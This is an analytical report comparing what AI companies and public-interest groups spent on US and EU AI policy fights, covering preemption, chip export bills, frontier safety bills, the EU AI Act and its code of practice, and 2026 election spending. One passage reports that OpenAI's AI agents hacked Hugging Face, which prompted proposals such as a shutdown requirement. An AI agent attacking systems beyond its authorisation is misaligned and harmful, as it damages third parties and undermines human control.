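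Many people could claim some credit for the moratorium's defeat. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped organise one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, according to *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, by ARI's own MacKenzie. It also helped gather 25,000 petitions and held a press conference for Republican state legislators. Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Children's safety groups and some technology companies also opposed the moratorium.

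Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators. Davis also said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral.

ARI made the opposition easy to see, but governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend state power, and some would surely have objected anyway. The conservative opponents mattered most because Republicans controlled the Senate, and Democrats and AI safety groups could not have removed the provision alone.

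### A second attempt and an executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so it attracts measures that might not pass by themselves. On 18 November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Sacks led the push, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz favoured a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

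Much of the summer's coalition opposed preemption again. Attorneys general wrote to Congress, as they had before, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter. ARI's MacKenzie writes in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters. Senator Ed Markey's office urged Senate Democrats in a letter to oppose the whole defence bill if it contained the measure. Members of the defence committees in both chambers also resisted, perhaps because they did not want a dispute over AI to delay their bill. On 2 December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

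Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and withheld funding. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must identify state laws that conflict with federal AI policy and withhold some broadband money from those states. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation.

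The administration has since had some success against individual states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill, which Encode and the Secure AI Project had supported. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia's defiance didn't seem to bother Republican voters, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

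Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but no court had ruled on them.

Elsewhere, the order did little to stop new laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

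### What the two sides spent on preemption

Nobody can calculate what either side spent on preemption alone. Issue One found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on all federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. ARI spent at a rate of roughly $450,000 to $700,000 per half-year on lobbying, and Encode reported spending $50,000 in the second quarter. The eight companies spent about 50 to 70 times as much as these two groups, though only part of the companies' money went towards the moratorium.

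This ratio leaves out the people who probably did most to defeat the proposal. Taxpayers fund the offices and staff of governors and attorneys general, and their letters to Congress do not appear in lobbying reports. Podcast appearances and text messages to the president do not appear there either. The ratio also omits ARI's coalition partners, some of which have their own lobbyists.

Industry also used research to make its case. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, neither of which seems possible to estimate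 so precisely.

### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

The roles were reversed in the fight over chips, where advocates of tighter rules needed a new law and Nvidia only had to block it.

The GAIN AI Act, by Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed on 9 October 2025, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. In September, Sacks had asked Senate Republicans to drop it because the administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Nvidia said it would not deprive American customers of chips, so the bill was unnecessary.

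Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met separately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. By then negotiators had left GAIN out of the final bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The meetings probably mattered less than the preceding months of White House opposition.

Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN bill. Nvidia reported spending about $4.9 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, so Banks's figure must be too high for that bill alone unless he was counting other kinds of spending. Nvidia's lobbying spending grew more than sevenfold that year, and Tanglis and O'Grady counted 28 people lobbying on AI for the company.

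But money alone can't explain Nvidia's success. Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Together they spent about $28 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly six times as much as Nvidia, though presumably little of it went to this bill. Nvidia had a large market at stake, and it also had the White House on its side.

Think tanks disagreed about GAIN. A Brookings Institution commentary, *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), warned that the bill would speed up China's AI development and reduce the prices American chipmakers could charge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a similar argument and compared the bill to a Biden administration rule that Trump had rescinded. Senators opposed to GAIN could therefore cite independent experts as well as Nvidia.

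Supporters of the GAIN bill feared that China would use American chips to strengthen its economy and armed forces. The most visible supporters were members of Congress who distrusted China. Supporters also included China hawks and AI safety advocates, according to Transport Topics, which names no think tank among them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studies export controls, and the American Security Fund lobbied on chip security that year, but it is unclear what part either group played in the bill.

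### The chip bills return

Nvidia's victory soon provoked a backlash. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by approving the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, over Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would require licences for exports of advanced chips, ban sales of the most powerful ones to countries such as China, and let Congress block individual licences. Its author was the committee's chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, and fifteen other Republicans cosponsored it.

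Sacks shared a social media post claiming that Republican critics of Trump and former Democratic officials were behind the bill. Mast said his final text drew partly on technical advice from the administration.

The same committee also passed the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling by requiring a way to verify where advanced chips are, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early November 2026, the Senate's new defence bill contained both measures, along with the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By then, the White House had helped write the part of OVERWATCH on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, but it had not endorsed any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls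 in defense bill* (2026).

A scandal then made Nvidia's position worse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at an Nvidia customer, who had a close relationship with Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the allegation unfounded, and Huang told Congress that he had not known she might be an asset. But the House committee had approved OVERWATCH nine months before the story broke, so the bill's support did not depend on the scandal.

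*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, by Eastland, reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose consent the three bills still needed to enter the final defence bill. The bills' text had changed little. Eastland reports that OVERWATCH would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a November version as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so the sponsors may have softened it.

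The equipment makers won a clearer concession. The MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines they had already sold to China. They will now be able to ask the United States for permission to service them.

Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, so none of this was law yet. Nvidia had still come much closer to defeat than a year earlier, despite spending record amounts on lobbying.

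### The frontier AI bills of 2026

After two failures, supporters of preemption began offering something in return. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

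In June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million new federal duties and, for three years, block state laws on the development of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the federal bill would take over the area covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

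Two software and technology trade associations supported the draft. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and other groups criticised its preemption clause, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against other state laws.

The draft was also too broad to move quickly. It might have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Its original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Disclosure and incident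 reporting are the main duties in California's SB 53.

That summer, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the many new proposals that the incident prompted. One bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Two years earlier, the Center for AI Policy's meetings in Congress had ended quickly when that idea came up. Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush.

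Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

By early December, Congress had three more demanding proposals. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

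| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Audits and disclosure, without binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Binding federal safety standards |
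| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. In effect, it could ban AI research that involves no people. But most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay when the technology changes this quickly.

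The administration had already acted without any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the way Trump officials already handle new models. They also report that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By their account, developers faced federal demands even without a law, though a president can withdraw them much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

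### Who contributed to the texts?

Research organisations' role in writing the three bills is largely undocumented. Hashim and colleagues do not say who helped draft them. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the original FRONTIER Act in July, but the quotes do not show whether those organisations helped write it. The Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the June draft, which had been released for comment.

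Advocacy groups' clearest influence on Congress is indirect. Hendrix cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the June draft borrowed from the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53, so some of the ideas they promoted probably reached Congress through state law. A group that cannot get a federal bill passed may still influence one this way, years later and without a record of its contribution.

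In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, asked senators for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. All three December bills met the last request, but FRONTIER contained no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act used government evaluators instead of the independent auditors that MONITOR and FRONTIER relied on.

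The letter's effect is hard to judge because Trahan published the change to FRONTIER's preemption clause on 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. She no longer needed to give up state laws to attract Republican votes in the next House, so the election may have mattered more than the letter.

### Why could the outspent side block a bill but not pass one?

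Five fights are too few for a statistical test, but they differ enough to rule out some simple explanations.

| Fight | Who wanted a new law | Position of Trump or the White House | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Large technology companies | Advisers in favour, Trump not specific | Removed |
| Preemption in the defence bill, December 2025 | Large technology companies | In favour | Left out |
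| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | China hawks, safety advocates, Microsoft and Amazon | Against | Left out |
| Frontier safety bills, 2026 | Safety advocates and some legislators | Trump dismissive of calls for a slowdown | None passed |
| Three chip bills, 2026 | China hawks in both parties | Involved, but no endorsement | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |

The side that wanted a new law lost the first three fights and had not won the fourth, as Baumgartner and colleagues' research would predict. The technology companies' two defeats on preemption therefore do not show that their lobbying was useless.

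The ordinary advantage of defending existing policy only partly explains the 2025 results. The moratorium and GAIN were each already in a bill that was likely to pass, so their opponents had to get them removed. The opponents still had an advantage, because Republican leaders cared more about the tax and defence bills than about AI and would rather drop a disputed provision than risk the whole bill. Markey used the same reluctance to risk the bill when he called for votes against the defence bill.

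Access to the president was more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Trump publicly asked for preemption in November 2025 but couldn't get it into the defence bill, whereas Congress dropped GAIN when the White House opposed it. Trump's silence on the moratorium may also have helped its opponents. Axios (2025) noted that he never said anything specific about it, although Davis's text message is weak evidence of why. Access did get the companies an executive order, and it got Nvidia permission to sell the H200.

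Public opinion favoured regulation throughout. In a Gallup survey cited by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. These majorities may have made senators reluctant to vote for the moratorium, but they cannot explain why the same Congress passed no safety law. Respondents were also not asked whether the rules should come from Washington or the states.

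Republican support explains more of the difference. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and a Republican senator was willing to lead the fight against it. OVERWATCH had 16 Republican sponsors in a Republican House, because it was about competition with China as well as AI. In early December 2026, the three frontier bills had one Republican sponsor in total.

Members of the coalition against preemption also agreed mainly on what they opposed. Heritage and the AFL-CIO could both defend the states' right to regulate AI without agreeing on what the rules should be. A frontier safety law requires agreement on which companies to cover, who tests the models and when the government can stop a release. Some conservatives who opposed the moratorium wanted only limited federal rules.

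Preemption stood in the way of a deal. For most of 2026, the main bipartisan proposal was Obernolte's offer of federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Many safety and consumer groups refused the exchange. When Trahan rewrote FRONTIER to let stronger state laws survive, Obernolte did not join her on the new version, though they were still talking. By protecting the state laws, the advocates made it harder to pass a federal one. That may have been sensible, since California, New York and Illinois already had laws and the first version of FRONTIER might never have passed.

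Any of the three bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

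## Is the gap as wide in the European Union?

The European Union adopted a binding AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Technology companies probably outspend public-interest groups by about as much in Brussels as in Washington, but researchers have had a more formal role in writing the EU's rules.

### What organisations must declare

Lobbyists in Brussels report to the Transparency Register, a public database shared by the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Registration is officially voluntary, but commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. Since December 2024 a similar rule has applied to more than 1,400 Commission officials. That helps explain why 4,112 organisations joined in 2025, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), a report for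 the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Members of the European Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

The register differs from American lobbying reports in several ways.

| | US federal reports | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every quarter | At least once a year |
| What a company declares | Estimated lobbying spending | A range for its lobbying costs |
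| What a non-profit declares | Estimated lobbying spending | Its whole budget and largest funders |
| Research meant to influence policy | Mostly excluded | Included |
| Advertising meant to influence policy | Mostly excluded | Included |

European totals therefore cover some activities that American ones leave out. Neither system shows how much an organisation spent on a particular law.

Non-profits must name a donor only if the donor gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. Since September 2021, they have not had to report a separate figure for lobbying. ALTER-EU, which campaigns for lobbying transparency, warned that people would mistake a charity's whole budget for its lobbying budget. That mistake could be large. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, declared lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2020, according to its page on LobbyFacts,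 a website that archives register entries. Its total income in 2025 was €2.47 million.

The heaviest penalty for breaking the register's code of conduct is removal and a ban of up to two years. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, lists 189 companies and business associations that each declared at least €1 million in lobbying spending, and describes at least 16 of those amounts as implausibly high. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence, but their totals rely on what the companies themselves declare.

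### What the companies spend

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on EU lobbying, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated this by adding up the declarations of 733 companies and associations. They used the lowest amount in each declared range (*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*), so the true total could be higher. Their earlier totals were €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025).

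The 2026 report puts technology lobbying at €73 million. This total is lower than the previous one because it leaves out organisations that declared less than €1 million, not because spending fell. The 23 organisations it includes have increased their spending by 58% since 2020.

The table shows the largest companies' declarations in millions of euros. The 2020 amounts and Amazon's 2025 amount are calculated from the increases LobbyControl reports.

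| Company | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4.25 | 10 | 10 or more |
| Amazon | 1.75 | 7 | 9 |
| Apple | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qualcomm | 1.25 | – | 4.5 |

Meta spends far more on lobbying in Washington than in Brussels. In both cities, the technology companies' totals cover much more than AI. In Brussels, for example, they also lobby on data protection, competition and social media.

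### What public-interest groups spend

EDRi (2026) reports that it had 19 full-time employees and one part-time employee at the end of 2025. It spent €2.39 million that year, including €670,410 on advocacy, much of which concerned subjects other than AI. Foundations supplied 72% of its income. Companies gave 17%, led by Vodafone Germany with €250,000.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had a budget of €1.99 million in 2023. Five donors provided about 96% of it, including €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Four people did The Future Society's EU lobbying, the equivalent of two full-time jobs, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries* (2024) lists the equivalent of 18 full-time lobbyists for Meta in 2023.

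Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. If between a tenth and a half of that concerned AI, the same assumption used for the United States, they spent roughly €3.5 million to €17.5 million on AI lobbying, or 5 to 26 times what EDRi spent on all its advocacy. Including other non-profits would lower the ratio, and counting only EDRi's work on AI would raise it. The range overlaps with the American estimate of 7 to 41 times, so there is no good evidence that the gap is much narrower in Europe.

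The main specialised funder is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, including the Hewlett Foundation and a Dutch lottery foundation. It raised €10 million from 18 funders in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Since 2020 it has awarded €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries. EDRi received €128,434 from the fund in 2025.

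The €10 million is about what Meta declares for one year of lobbying, and the whole technology industry spends that much in 24 days. The fund's grants also have to cover much more than lobbying in Brussels. Its grantees have investigated government algorithms, opposed data centres and campaigned for protections for children who use chatbots.

### Who gets meetings?

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) make up 27% of the organisations on the register but took part in only 16% of the Commission's recorded meetings. Kergueno counted 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and April 2026. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests.

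NGOs' share of meetings with Commission cabinet members also fell, from 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as president to 16% in her second, according to an analysis by the news service Table.Media that LobbyControl cites. The shares are more informative than the totals because officials now have to record many meetings they could once leave out.

These figures cover every subject, and no published count separates out meetings on AI. The archived entries do allow a rough comparison between individual organisations. Meta had 223 high-level Commission meetings on record by November 2024, and The Future Society had seven by September, five of them about the AI Act.

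### Do European think tanks favour business?

In *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, Le Goff (2025) argues that European think tanks write about AI's environmental effects from a mainly business-friendly position and are open to capture by industry. He cites only two examples, an event at the Brussels think tank Bruegel and a report on data centres from CERRE, another Brussels think tank. He co-wrote the CERRE report. Neither example shows that a donor changed a think tank's conclusions.

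LobbyControl gives a clearer example of shared interests. It says large technology companies fund the Center for Data Innovation, which urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws". But not all Brussels think tanks take this side. Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre co-wrote a newspaper article criticising the idea that deregulation always helps innovation.

### General-purpose models in the AI Act

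General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly regulated AI by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for these models.

OpenAI did not want its models to count as high-risk automatically. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine later published, it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The AI Now Institute took the opposite view in an April 2023 brief that more than 50 experts and organisations signed. It said the law should cover a model's development as well as its later uses, because developers make decisions that their customers cannot easily correct. FLI also wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose models, according to *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister).

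The European Parliament agreed with the researchers in its June 2023 position, which would have required developers to assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, replied in an open letter that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness.

The most serious challenge came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, at first without penalties. They wanted to protect European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both of which had lobbied against strict rules. Mistral was seven months old, but one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Its influence came more from that connection and the government's hopes for a French competitor to OpenAI than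 from a large lobbying budget.

That September, The Future Society had proposed a different solution, in which the requirements for a model would increase with its capabilities. It discussed the Act with members of commissioners' cabinets once in October and twice in late November, when the three governments' proposal threatened to block an agreement.

Negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation, though many open models are exempt. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach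 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The three governments therefore failed to keep the rules voluntary, but part of their idea survived. A developer can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice, which sets out much of the practical detail. The two tiers resemble The Future Society's proposal, but the Commission and the Spanish officials leading the Council's negotiations also favoured tiers. Three meetings are therefore weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

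### The code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the code. The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and other participants could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had extra access through their own workshops with the chairs.

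One dispute concerned outside testing. FLI wanted the code to require checks by qualified, independent third parties, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025). The final code, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes close to this. Developers must have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed and when the developer has searched properly but found nobody qualified.

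FLI may not deserve much credit, because several of the chairs had studied how to evaluate AI systems. The register records little influence of this kind, since experts do not have to register when they answer an official's specific request for information.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

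### Delaying the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. While preparing the package, it held five "reality check" workshops. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 attendees represented companies and nine represented civil society organisations.

LobbyControl says the package closely mirrors the demands of large technology companies. That is plausible, but others also called for changes. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had criticised the Act in a 2024 report on competitiveness, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules for high-risk AI were delayed partly so that companies would first have the technical standards needed to apply them.

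*Open Letter*, from Amnesty International and other groups, asked legislators to reject the AI part entirely. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed a narrower change, the removal of a registration duty in Article 49(2). They said the removal would weaken enforcement and save companies very little.

The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The new law took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

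The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Act keeps its risk-based structure, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The main changes listed by Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, include a ban on explicit deepfakes but no cut to the duties on general-purpose models. Meta complained that the Commission's package "falls significantly short" and wanted the EU to pause its planned digital laws as well. The other part of the package, which would change data protection law, was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

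### Can expert seats make up for less money?

Official seats helped researchers most when the EU had already decided to regulate and needed people who understood the technology. The code's chairs could write outside testing into a draft themselves, while a lobbyist would have had to persuade someone else to do it. But the chairs could not make Meta sign the code, and they had no vote on whether to delay other parts of the Act.

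The seats also depend on the Commission, which chose the chairs and decided how the drafting would work. When it prepared the omnibus, it relied on workshops where companies outnumbered civil society groups by more than twelve to one.

The AI Act gives researchers a more lasting role through a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model. The panel can trigger an investigation, but only the Commission can order a developer to act.

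## Did the money spent on the 2026 elections close the gap?

The money closed the gap in races for Congress, at least in dollars. By 20 October 2026, groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards had spent about $39 million on candidates, compared with about $34 million from Leading the Future, the AI industry's main campaign network. Spending on lobbying was never that close. More than a third of the $39 million, however, went towards electing one candidate, who lost, and the charities that do most AI policy research are not allowed to spend money on elections.

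### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants a single federal AI framework that would override state laws, and it works through two partisan super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Other donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity.

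The network was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help friendly candidates in both parties and defeat hostile ones. The two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, which hosts the technology writer Molly White's tracker of such spending.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Its parent organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). The group has a super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a bipartisan one, also called Public First.

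The networks disagree less than the labels "pro-AI" and "pro-safety" suggest. Both accept some rules, including protections for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future supports the weaker version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed. Carson would accept preemption if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

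### Anthropic's share of Public First's money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Scripps News probably overstates Anthropic's share of the group's $80 million by reporting it as half. Public First Action announced the $80 million in June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That was a quarter of the total. If the second gift came on top of the $80 million, it raised Anthropic's share to 40%, though any later gifts from other donors would have lowered it.

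Neither of Anthropic's gifts may be used to influence an election. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) said both were only for public education and policy work. Many news outlets had treated the first gift as campaign money. Anthropic corrected them only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

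The restriction is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic's gifts free up other donors' money for campaigns. A 501(c)(4) cannot have elections as its primary activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on them. A group with $40 million from other donors could therefore spend just under $20 million on elections. If Anthropic adds $40 million for education, the group can spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections.

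Some advertising also falls between education and campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements praising Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer points out that such advertisements do not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, because they do not tell anyone how to vote.

It is mostly unclear who paid for Public First's campaigns. Public First Action, which does not name its donors, gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the bipartisan super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million in total.

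### Pledged, raised and spent

Leading the Future announced far more money than its filings show. It first claimed more than $100 million, then $125 million, then $140 million. But it raised only $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Citation Needed put the total for its three super PACs at $75.8 million by about July 2026.

Some of the difference was money that had only been promised. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors.

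Public First's finances are even harder to follow. In April, when its super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in election spending, Transformer suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger". By about July, they had disclosed $20.8 million. White's tracker showed only $9.2 million coming in, presumably because the super PACs reported their spending sooner than their donations.

The table compares three counts of spending, in millions of dollars, from White, CNBC (as summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*) and NDTV Profit.

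| What the count covers | Leading the Future | Groups favouring stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Federal candidates, to about July 2026 | 24.7 | 20.8 (Public First only) |
| Federal candidates, filings to 20 October | about 34 | about 39 (all groups) |
| The midterms as a whole | at least 54 | over 63 (Public First only, by its own count) |

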